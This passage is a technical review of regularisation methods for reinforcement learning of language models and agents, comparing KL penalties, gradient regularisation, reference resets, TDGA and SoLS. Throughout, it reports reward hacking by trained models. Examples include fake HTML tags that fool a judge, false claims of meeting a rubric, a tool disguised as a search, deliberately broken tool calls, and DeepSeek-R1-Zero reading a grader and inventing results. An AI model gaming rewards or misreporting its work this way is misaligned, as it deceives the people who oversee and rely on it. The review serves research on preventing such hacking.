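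The trainer computes the usual gradient g₁, moves the weights slightly uphill on the loss, and computes a second gradient g₂ on the same samples. It then restores the weights and takes a step with the combined gradient g. ε is the size of the temporary move, not PPO's clipping limit, and γ sets the strength of the regularisation.

A single weight might have g₁ = 2, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.01. If the gradient grows as the loss falls, it is smaller uphill, so g₂ might be 1.99. The combined gradient is then 2 + 10 × (1.99 − 2) = 1.9, which makes the step 5 percent smaller. The method therefore takes smaller steps when the policy enters a region where the reward rises at an increasing rate.

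Ackermann and colleagues used an ε of 0.001 throughout. They moved only the transformer blocks and left the embedding and output layers alone. They also clipped both gradients at a norm of 10 and the combined one at 1. (The formula above follows their code. The update printed in the paper has γ/2 in place of γ, so the same γ gives half the strength.)

In the MATH experiments, the second gradient increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so a whole training step became only about 1 percent slower. The method needs no reference policy.

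#### Results with a reward model

The main test on general instructions used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of user requests, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models. It also judged the final win rates against reference answers:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL without regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
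| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Every form of regularisation did better than none at every model size, and gradient regularisation did best. For the 3B model, the researchers tried two values of β and only one of γ, so extra tuning of γ does not explain the result.

The KL baseline may have been weaker than necessary because its loss used K3, the TRL library's standard KL estimate, which protects less against very unlikely text. The comparison also depends on GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, and a policy can learn to exploit a judge's errors even when it is trained with a reward model that imitates the judge.

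With the 1.5B-parameter model, the researchers repeated the pipeline three times, including the supervised training and the reward model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points in every run. Reference resets scored highest in one run, which had the most accurate reward model. They reached 42.4 percent, compared with 40.2 for gradient regularisation and 38.5 for the KL penalty.

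#### Results with rules and judges

Ackermann and colleagues also trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In some runs a rule checked the answer. In others, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct saw the problem, the correct answer and the response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. These are the true accuracies on test problems:

| Correctness score | Policy | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
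|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from a rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the reward came from a judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9 percent without the penalty. Policies trained without it wrote excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge. The gradient norm increased as this began, so a rise in it is a useful warning sign in this setting.

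The penalty's benefit to the smaller model under a judge is less certain, because the 3.5-point gap is similar to the variation between seeds. The researchers did not tune β or γ for these runs. They tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation and with no regularisation, but apparently not with the KL penalty. This may have put the KL penalty at a disadvantage.

Regularisation helped even though a rule decided what was correct. The reward included up to 3 points for formatting, compared with 2 for correctness, and unregularised policies concentrated on the format. Policies with gradient regularisation gave up a little formatting reward for better accuracy. Rebalancing the points might achieve some of the same gain more simply.

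On harder problems from the MATH dataset, the 1.5B model reached 57.6 percent accuracy with gradient regularisation and 54.8 percent without it. In the hardest group of problems, accuracy without regularisation fell from 15.2 percent at step 250 to 14.3 percent at step 1,000, while accuracy with gradient regularisation rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent. This experiment did not include a KL penalty.

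These GSM8K runs are the best direct evidence that the reward source matters, but they are not a close match for open-ended text. The judge was given the correct answer, and both the judge and the policies were small.

### Reference resets with a reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the gold judge. They reset the reference every 200 steps, and allowed themselves a much stronger penalty than with a fixed reference. For the Pythia 1B model, they searched β from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without them. The gold judge preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written ones at these rates:

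| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In the Pythia 1B model, Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference worked better than lowering β with a fixed reference. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, but a significantly higher gold reward. No constant β with a fixed reference matched the results with resets. Lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resets. This suggests that resets do more than change the optimum, because otherwise a lower β with a fixed reference would do just as well.

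They attribute the difference to the path that training takes. After each reset, the gradient norm jumps and then falls, and the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error fall with it. The next stage therefore starts from a policy on which the reward model is more accurate, and the new penalty keeps the policy near that point. The gradient norm falls mostly after the reward levels off, so training has to continue for a while before the next reset. ProRL resets when the reward stagnates, which might be too early for this purpose.

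The experiment rules out a lower β as the explanation in that setting. It supports the flatness explanation but does not prove it, because resets also change other things, including how far the policy can move in each stage. The AlpacaFarm results are also much less favourable to resets, which were 3.6 points behind an ordinary KL penalty with a 3B model.

### Trusted-direction gradient alignment

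The flat-optimum argument suggests that gradient regularisation could fail on a hack that works reliably. Deng, Huang and colleagues report such a failure in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a workshop paper from May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They then measured true reward with the loophole removed.

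Their own method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), limits the direction of updates. It begins with a small number of supervised steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition then splits the resulting change into separate directions and ranks them by size. TDGA keeps the K largest and projects every later RL gradient G onto them:

$$G_{\text{trusted}}=U\,\Lambda\,U^{\top}G$$

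U contains the K directions, and Λ weights each by its share of their total size. If three directions have sizes 6, 3 and 1, the update keeps 60, 30 and 10 percent of the gradient along them and discards everything else. These were the true rewards:

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
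| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A plausible reason is that the loophole works whatever else the response contains, so exploiting it is not a sharp optimum. Deng and colleagues do not report tuning γ for this task, so stronger regularisation might have worked better. All the runs also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not prevent the collapse either.

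TDGA relies on clean data to define the right directions, so a team training on open-ended text would need demonstrations that are good enough to define them well and varied enough not to block useful learning. Discarding much of the gradient could also delay hacking simply by slowing learning, although the high peak rewards suggest that this is not the full explanation. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and its evidence comes from one model and one loophole.

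### Why studies of the KL penalty disagree

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve gold reward, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that it did not stop reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues, however, found that it helped considerably. Several differences between the studies could explain these conflicting results, but researchers have tested only some of them.

The source of the reward is the best-supported basis for deciding whether to keep the KL penalty. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues kept the problems, the policies and β the same and changed only whether a rule or a judge scored correctness. The penalty hurt or had no effect when the rule scored the answers, but it greatly helped the larger model when the judge did.

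Different stopping rules are only part of the answer. The 1.9 percent accuracy comes from a run that continued long after its true accuracy had peaked, so stopping it earlier would have made the KL penalty look less valuable. But on AlpacaFarm, the researchers used win rates from a trusted judge to decide when to stop each run early, and the 3B model still did 8.6 points better with the penalty. Early stopping therefore did not replace the penalty there.

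The studies also control for different things. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL from the reference, where a penalty could help only by finding a better policy at that distance. Most other comparisons match training steps or use each method's best checkpoint, so a penalty can do better simply by slowing the policy's drift from the reference. Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL for summaries, and resets still did better than fixed penalties. They did not do this for the ordinary KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, so its advantage there could still come partly from less drift.

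The range of β is harder to assess. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried values up to 0.1 without success, while Ackermann and colleagues succeeded with 0.05. These values are not directly comparable, because the reward scales differ and the GRPO variant in the second study does not divide by the standard deviation. According to the formula for the optimum, one extra point of reward at β = 0.05 multiplies a response's odds by about 500 million. The KL penalty on GSM8K may therefore have delayed the hack beyond the end of the run instead of preventing it, and longer runs would show which.

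A penalty should help less when the judge is stronger. Ackermann and colleagues tested a related prediction with their three reward models and found that gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage over the KL penalty and resets when the reward model was weak. They did not test whether the advantage of a KL penalty over no penalty is also clearest with a weak reward model, or whether the correct KL gradient would have closed the gap with gradient regularisation.

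Some results on the KL penalty seem to conflict only because they involve different penalties. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse and training reused each batch. The models were small and trained from scratch, and the KL term measured distance from the policy that generated the samples. The result therefore supports using a trust region but doesn't show whether to keep a penalty against the starting model.

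### Choosing by reward type

The evidence supports different starting points for different rewards:

| Reward | Starting choice | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the whole result | Trust region, with β = 0 | Add a small penalty or resets if old samples cause instability or other skills get worse |
| A program checks the answer and gives points for format | β = 0, with most of the points for correctness | Try gradient regularisation if accuracy falls while the total reward rises |
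| A model compares the response with a known answer | KL penalty or gradient regularisation | Remove it only if a stronger checker still agrees with the reward late in a long run |
| A reward model or judge grades free text | KL penalty with the correct gradient, and early stopping by gold reward | Switch to gradient regularisation if it gives a higher gold reward in a trial run |

For free text, the KL penalty is the first choice mainly because its behaviour is better understood. Gradient regularisation has scored better so far, but those results come from one research group and from models of at most 3 billion parameters, and TDGA's test shows that it can fail. Trying both methods at that scale takes little compute. The team should test the same number of settings for each method, and compare the results both at similar KL from the starting model and at each method's best checkpoint.

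Many runs mix maths problems with essays, and a single β that protects the essays can slow progress on the maths. Setting β separately for each type of prompt is a natural solution, though none of these studies tested it. If policies learn the same hack at every reasonable β, more tuning is unlikely to help, and the team should repair or replace the judge.

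## Constraining only some updates when actions have a fixed format

Some methods for training agents limit policy updates only when they come from failures. The main example is Succeed or Learn Slowly (SoLS), which Papoudakis and colleagues developed for agents that operate phone apps. SoLS does not limit updates from successes and has no KL penalty against the starting model.

The agent writes each command in a JSON-style format, such as `{"action-type": "click", "action-extra": "Save"}`, and can choose from eleven types of action. The reward for an episode is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it runs out of steps.

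Papoudakis and colleagues argue that a fixed format keeps outputs valid, which makes reward hacking less of a concern. They also argue that negative updates can damage the model, because lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others, including tokens that make no sense in the action format.

These arguments are slightly in tension. The model learned the format from examples, so if negative updates can make it forget the format, the format alone can't keep its outputs valid. The reward hacking argument is also about total drift from the starting model, whereas SoLS changes the limit on drift from the behaviour policy, so a team could accept either argument without the other.

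### Where the lost probability goes

The softmax function turns a model's logits, z_v, into token probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the policy samples token a, the derivative of ln p_a is 1 − p_a with respect to the token's own logit, and −p_v with respect to the logit of any other token v. If training could adjust the logits directly, a gradient step of size η with advantage A would change them by

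$$\Delta z_a=\eta A\,(1-p_a),\qquad \Delta z_v=-\eta A\,p_v$$

When A is negative, the sampled token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same pattern for GRPO and notes that the most likely alternative gets the largest increase.

Suppose the model is about to name its action type and only four tokens are possible. "Tap" means much the same as "click", but it isn't one of the allowed commands. With η = 1 and an advantage of −1, the probabilities change as follows:

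| Token | Valid | Before | After penalising "click" | After penalising "tap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | Yes | 0.700 | 0.595 | 0.829 |
| scroll | Yes | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.144 |
| tap | No | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| the | No | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Penalising "click" moves just under a quarter of its lost probability to invalid tokens and the rest to "scroll". Penalising "tap" instead raises the probability of "click" so much that "scroll" and "the" become less likely, even though their logits rise. Researchers call this the squeezing effect, and *Gradient Coupling* (2025) warns that it can reinforce an agent's mistakes. If "click" were also wrong on this screen, penalising "tap" would increase the more common of the two errors.

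The argument about unsuitable tokens is therefore correct, but the damage depends on which other tokens are likely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, most of the probability that one loses goes to the others. After supervised training on correctly formatted commands, most of those tokens should be valid.

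The danger is greater where only one token is valid, such as the quotation mark that closes a field, because all the probability it loses goes to invalid tokens. Each penalty moves very little probability at first, because 1 − p_a is tiny. If the correct token starts at 0.99 and has a single alternative, nearly 50 of these penalties bring it down to 0.9, but only six more bring it below 0.5. This is a good reason to limit how far negative updates can push a likely token, and it fits the earlier finding that large drops of this kind caused training to collapse.

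But negative updates are not always harmful. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two Qwen models on maths using only their incorrect responses, and accuracy rose. Qwen3-4B solved 94.0 percent of the MATH test problems in one attempt, compared with 93.9 percent under GRPO. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct responses improved its single-attempt accuracy, but the model solved fewer problems than before training when allowed more than eight attempts.

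Zhu and colleagues explain that when a negative update makes a response less likely, the probability it loses goes to continuations that were already likely under the model. Many of those continuations are reasonable in a maths solution, but in a phone command they may be invalid, or valid but useless. This difference could explain why the two studies reach such different conclusions about negative updates, but neither compares the two settings directly.

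### Learning only from good steps

One way to avoid harmful negative updates is to have none. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, trained a vision-language model with 1.3 billion parameters to operate Android devices from screenshots. DigiRL estimates the advantage of every step, discards steps below a threshold, and trains the policy to imitate the rest. For any step h before the last, the advantage is

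$$A_h=\lambda^{H-h}R+\big(1-\lambda^{H-h}R\big)\big(V_{h+1}-V_h\big)$$

R is the episode's final reward, H is the maximum number of steps, V is the predicted chance of success, and λ sets how much credit earlier steps get for a success. In a failed episode R is 0, so the advantage is the change in the predicted chance of success. A step that raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.5 has an advantage of 0.1. With the threshold of 0.05 that Papoudakis and colleagues used in their version, DigiRL would keep this step even though the episode failed.

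DigiRL raised the success rate on held-out web shopping tasks from 17.7 to 67.2 percent. Imitating only successful episodes, without filtering individual steps, reached 57.8 percent. *WebGym* (2026) used this simpler method to train an 8-billion-parameter web agent, raising its success rate on test tasks from 26.2 to 42.9 percent.

The drawback is that training never directly discourages a mistake. A bad action becomes less likely only when the policy samples a better one on a similar screen and is trained to imitate it.

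### How SoLS differs from PPO

SoLS learns from failures, but only while the policy remains close to the one that produced them. With ρ as the importance ratio, its policy gradient is

$$g=\begin{cases}\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } A>0 \text{ or } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

PPO and SoLS agree while the ratio is within the limits. With ε = 0.2, they differ in two of these three cases outside them:

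| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | SoLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.5 | No gradient | Raises the probability further |
| Negative | 0.7 | No gradient | No gradient |
| Negative | 1.3 | Lowers the probability | No gradient |

In the last row, the ratio of 1.3 means that an action from a failed episode has become 30 percent more likely since the agent took it, perhaps because other updates changed the same weights. PPO would lower its probability, which would also move the policy back towards the behaviour policy. SoLS blocks that correction, so the action keeps its higher probability until the agent takes it again and the new sample resets the ratio to about 1.

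This is hard to justify as a trust region, especially since most of DRPO's benefit seemed to come from corrections of this kind. However, the upper limit would protect SoLS from the very large weights that the training-inference mismatch can give to tokens from bad responses.

#### Which steps count as negative

SoLS computes the advantage as R − V, where R is the final reward and V is the value function's prediction. Since R is either 0 or 1 and V always lies between them, the advantage is positive at every step of a successful episode and negative at every step of a failed one.

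If the agent opens the right app, fills in the form correctly and then misses the Save button, the correct steps get negative advantages too. The correct steps near the end may get the most negative ones, because V is highest when the agent has almost finished. Successful attempts that pass through the same screens should offset this on average, but there are few of them early in training. The risk of penalizing correct steps is arguably a better reason for caution with failures than the argument about unsuitable tokens.

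#### Replaying successful steps

Each step in the emulator takes four to five seconds, and most early episodes fail, so SoLS reuses steps from successful ones. Its Successful Transition Replay stores the 50 most recent of these steps for each task. Each of the eight parallel processes keeps its own store and adds 50 stored steps to every 100 new ones for training.

Stored steps always have positive advantages, so SoLS never clips them, however old they are. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 when the agent took it. PPO would stop raising that probability at 0.12. SoLS would keep raising it, and the importance ratio would give the action more weight as its probability rose. If we treat the action as a single choice, the gradient on its logit is ρ(1 − p)A. With an advantage of 1, this grows from 0.9 at a probability of 0.10 to 2.5 at 0.50, then falls back to 0.9 at 0.90.

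An action that succeeds by luck can therefore quickly dominate the policy. The value function partly protects against this, because the advantage shrinks as the function learns to predict success.

### The phone experiment

Papoudakis and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AndroidControl, a collection of human demonstrations covering more than 13,000 tasks in 833 apps. They then ran 15,000 episodes of RL on 80 of the 116 tasks in *AndroidWorld* (2024), a benchmark that runs apps in an Android emulator. The demonstrations covered almost none of these apps. The success rates on the 80 tasks were:

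| Method | Treatment of failures | Replay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | No RL | No | 22.1% |
| PPO | Usual one-sided clipping | No | 28.3% |
| A2C | No limit | Yes | 32.1% |
| DigiRL | Discards steps with low advantages | Yes | 38.8% |
| SoLS | Blocks updates outside the ratio limits | Yes | 51.3% |

SoLS also did better than the best agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 43.8 percent. SoLS took about 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 40 to 60 seconds for the GPT-4o agent.

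The cleanest comparison is with A2C, an older actor-critic algorithm that used the same replay and treated successes exactly as SoLS does. The gap of 19 points, or about 15 tasks, therefore comes from limiting negative updates. This is good evidence for having some limit on them, but it doesn't show that SoLS's two-sided limit is better than PPO's one-sided limit, because A2C had neither.

The gap between SoLS and DigiRL suggests that failures are worth learning from, but the two methods also differ in how they calculate advantages and weight successful steps. DigiRL doesn't use importance ratios, for example.

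PPO's result in the table is the least informative because PPO had no replay and made two passes over each batch instead of one. SoLS without replay still beat PPO with replay in a separate comparison, so replay can't explain the whole gap. But SoLS differs from PPO in how it handles both successes and failures. Testing a version that leaves updates on successes unlimited and keeps PPO's rule for failures would show whether blocking the corrective updates helps or hurts.

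The reported uncertainty for SoLS is only 1.2 points, but it comes from three evaluation runs and may not reflect how much the result would vary between training runs.

Papoudakis and colleagues note that SoLS may settle on an action too soon if noise gives it a positive advantage early in training, and that performance may oscillate in environments where the same action sometimes works and sometimes fails. They add that SoLS depends heavily on the supervised model and cannot learn an interaction that neither this model nor exploration produces. Long presses, for instance, made up only 0.2 percent of the demonstrations. In one failed task, the agent tried to type a filename into a field that already contained text, because it had not learned to clear the field with a long press.

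### When a valid action earns an undeserved reward

The experiment does not test the claim that a fixed format makes reward hacking less of a concern. It has no run with a KL penalty, and its reward is unusually reliable. *AndroidWorld* mostly checks the device's state, for example by looking for a new row in an app's database, so an agent that earns the reward has almost always done the task. The experiment has both a fixed format and a reliable reward, and either could explain why SoLS works without a penalty.

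Papoudakis and colleagues left out tasks that ask the agent to verify something, because their evaluation checked for success after every step and would have made these tasks trivial. The fixed action format would not have stopped an agent from collecting that easy reward.

#### The same benchmark with a weaker reward

*GUI-Libra* (2026) tests this more directly. It trains agents that operate phones and websites by writing their reasoning and then a JSON command, with 13 common types of action. Its training data contains one demonstrated action for each screen. Most of the reward depends on matching that action, so an agent can get little reward for choosing a different sensible action.

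The researchers trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with and without a small KL penalty. The training rewards were nearly the same, but without the penalty, performance on AndroidWorld fell as the training reward rose, and entropy dropped sharply. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking.

These are the final results for the 3-billion-parameter model, with the middle column showing accuracy on individual steps in a corrected version of AndroidControl:

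| KL coefficient | AndroidControl, high-level goals | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 20.0% |

The gain on AndroidWorld is only about four tasks, and larger penalties removed it. Some of the decline without a penalty may be overfitting to a fixed set of 40,000 training steps. Even so, the penalty was of some use here despite the fixed format. The reward is probably the important difference from SoLS, although the models and training data also differed.

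*GUI-Libra* also supports penalizing failures less, but for another reason. An action that doesn't match the demonstration may still be correct, so the method shrinks negative advantages, usually most on screens where few sampled actions match. This raised the AndroidWorld success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 39.1 to 42.6 percent. The researchers warn that the method is sensitive to its settings.

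In agent training, the KL penalty can have uses unrelated to keeping outputs coherent. *AutoGLM* (2024) describes a web agent trained on a series of tasks, with a KL-constrained update to limit the policy's drift as the tasks changed.

#### Agents graded by a model

An imperfect reward does not always lead to obvious hacking. DigiRL's reward came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged whether the agent had completed each task and disagreed with people 2.8 percent of the time on average. After training, the success rates measured by the judge and by people still differed by at most 3 percentage points for almost all the models. But the main runs collected only about 1,000 episodes during online training, which gave the policy little time to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

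Even a small error rate matters when successes are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3 percent of failures and never rejects a success. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 3 percent of the accepted episodes are actually failures. If it succeeds only 2 percent of the time, about 60 percent are. Combining SoLS's replay with such a judge would store those failures as successes and reinforce them repeatedly, with no limit on the updates.

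In a robot task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, an agent earned reward when a vision-language model classified its attempt to assemble a nut as successful. The model often signaled success too early. During training, the agent earned more and more of this reward through valid movements without ever completing the task.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats the judge's mistakes as noise and adjusts the reward to try to correct for them before PPO uses it. Across three benchmarks, training on the adjusted reward raised success rates by 5.1 points more than training on the judge's raw scores, which also improved the agents. Correcting for average noise may not be enough in a longer training run, because a policy that learns to exploit the judge will produce false successes more often.

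#### Well-formed tool calls

Agents that use software tools must also write their calls in a fixed format, but the arguments can contain search queries, code or other text, so these agents have more freedom than SoLS's phone agent.

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents whose reward depended on correctly formatted tool calls and a correct final answer. The agents could earn this reward by making valid searches and ignoring the results. Some also came to rely on the same few tools regardless of the question. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar problem in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, and it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

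Selective updates can create an exploit. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the code editor company Cursor originally discarded samples with invalid tool calls when training its coding model, Composer. The model then learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The softmax calculation helps explain why. When training lowered the probability of ordinary failures, some of that probability could move to broken calls, which were never penalised. The team fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. DigiRL avoids this incentive because it penalises no failures, so no type of failure has an advantage over another.

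Composer also learned to avoid penalties through valid behaviour. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less often and changed the reward.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took such shortcuts in tasks that required several tool calls. In one task, the model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero passed every automated check by reading the checking script, inventing plausible results and saving them in a correctly formatted report, along with an empty model file.

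DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model, exploited the tasks in 13.9 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base model but relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, did so in 0.6 percent. Their training also differed in other ways, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 88 percent without reducing the models' success on the tasks.

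## Adapting selective updates to free text

The phone tasks SoLS was used on had a fixed format and a reliable reward, and free text graded by a judge has neither. Large negative updates are still the main threat to stability. But reward hacking comes mostly through the positive updates, which SoLS does not limit. The responses that a flawed judge rates highest include the ones it overrates, and positive updates make those responses more likely.

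No published study appears to test SoLS, or a similar rule, on free text graded by a judge. Papoudakis and colleagues evaluated SoLS only on phone tasks. The case against using it unchanged on free text is therefore an inference from the arithmetic of the updates, tests of related rules in maths, and studies of reward hacking in judged text.

### What counts as a success

In the phone tasks, a positive advantage means that the agent completed the task. When a judge scores the responses, the sign of a response's advantage depends on the other responses in its group, so a rule that limits only negative updates could limit the update for a response in one group but not for the same response in another. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason their split between positive and negative samples does not carry over cleanly to reward models.

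The sign of the advantage is even less informative once the policy has learned what the judge rewards. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examines policies trained on rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a judge checks. Late in one run, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2 percent of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric gives every response an advantage of zero, so even a small additional reward term, such as a length penalty, determines which responses count as successes.

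Some of those marks were undeserved. The policy increasingly stated that its response satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user wanted was missing, and the judge could give such responses high scores. A keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses for claiming to satisfy the rubric. These claims were therefore widespread, though a flagged response was not necessarily bad.

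### Why positive errors grow

Suppose response quality and the judge's errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. Among eight responses, the judge then overrates the top-scoring one by about one standard deviation on average and underrates the bottom-scoring one by the same amount. Selection alone therefore does not make positive updates more dangerous than negative ones.

Underrating and overrating a response have different effects as training continues. When samples come from the current policy, the expected gradient on a response's logit is its probability times its advantage. If the judge underrates a good response, the gradient weakens as the response becomes rarer, and the policy loses that response but keeps the other good ones. If the judge overrates a response, the gradient grows with the response's probability. At the same advantage, it is 50 times as large at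 a probability of 50 percent as at 1 percent, and it shrinks only as the average reward approaches the inflated score.

Random scoring errors on individual responses do limited damage because the policy can't exploit them on other prompts. But claiming to have met the criteria raises scores on many prompts, so training can reinforce this behavior thousands of times.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of medical text, frontier models compared a trained policy with its starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent without it. The strong judge used in training had applied the criteria well, so the problem was mainly what the criteria left out.

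*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in clinical consultations. Without the rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all of them. On the same responses, a single judge found a gain on the criteria used for training and a loss on criteria from physicians, so a judge that applied the same rubric more accurately would not have helped much.

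A limit on negative updates offers no protection here. An overrated response scores above average, so the limit never applies to it.

### Eight responses, one overrated

Take a prompt with eight possible responses, each with a probability of 12.5 percent under the reference policy. The judge scores them out of 10:

| Responses | Judge's score | Gold score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overrated | 9 | 2 | +2.875 |
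| Three good | 8 | 8 | +1.875 |
| Four weak | 4 | 4 | −2.125 |

Assume the strictest possible limit on failures, so that the weak responses cause no updates at all. Each update adds 0.1 times the advantage to the log-probability of the other four responses, and then rescales all eight probabilities to sum to 1. The second version also charges each positive sample for its drift from the reference. It replaces the advantage with

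$$A_i-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)},\qquad \beta=2$$

These are the results:

| Updates | Overrated response, no penalty | Average gold score | Overrated response, with penalty | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 5.25 | 12.5% | 5.25 |
| 5 | 27% | 5.40 | 23% | 5.49 |
| 10 | 43% | 5.04 | 28% | 5.61 |
| 30 | 87% | 2.78 | 34% | 5.82 |

Without the penalty, the gold score rises briefly while the good responses displace the weak ones, then falls, even as the judge's average score climbs from 6.1 to 8.9 over the same 30 updates. PPO's usual clipping would not stop this if every update used fresh samples, because no single update raises the overrated response's probability by more than 19 percent.

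With the penalty, the overrated response never becomes more than e^(1/2), or 1.65, times as likely as each good one. The exponent is the score gap, 1, divided by β, 2. With a β of 0.2, the factor would be 148 and the overrated response's probability would approach 98 percent.

The example keeps the advantages fixed, as if the trainer were replaying stored samples. Recomputing them would slow the takeover but not prevent it, because once the average passes 8, the overrated response is the only one with a positive advantage.

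Adding the negative updates back would not help either. They would remove the weak responses faster, but the odds between the overrated response and each good one would be the same after every update. If advantages are recomputed, the three good responses fall below the average once the weak ones have nearly disappeared, and negative updates start to push them down. The risk of reward hacking is therefore greatest in positive updates, but negative updates can add to it.

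### Training only on successes

The closest tests of one-sided rules on text come from maths, where a program checked the answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared rules that use correct responses, incorrect ones, or both. Their simplest method, RAFT, samples four responses per problem, keeps the correct ones and trains the policy to imitate them. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and PPO's clipping. These are average scores on three sets of maths problems:

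| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Correct responses | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Correct responses, with ratios and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | All responses, with rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | All responses, relative to the group average | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only problems with both right and wrong responses | 56.4 | 28.5 |

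Training on successes alone improved the policy faster than GRPO at first, but entropy fell much more quickly, progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO ended slightly ahead. KL from the initial policy also rose faster early on. In maths, this early drift came with higher accuracy, but with a flawed judge it would also bring the policy sooner to text that the judge scores inaccurately.

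Xiong and colleagues also ran RAFT with importance ratios but no clipping, which is essentially how SoLS handles a success. This did worse than plain RAFT, which has neither. They suggest that clipping is rarely triggered but matters when a ratio has moved far from 1. This is the most direct evidence against leaving positive updates on text unlimited, and every positive sample in that setting had the right answer, so an unreliable judge could only make the problem worse.

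Their other main finding was that Reinforce improved most when they removed the problems on which every response was wrong. GRPO already ignores these problems because all the responses get the same score. But a judge rarely gives eight bad essays the same score, so GRPO would train on the small differences between them. For judged text, the nearest equivalent would be to skip groups whose scores barely differ, though Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

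### Training only on failures

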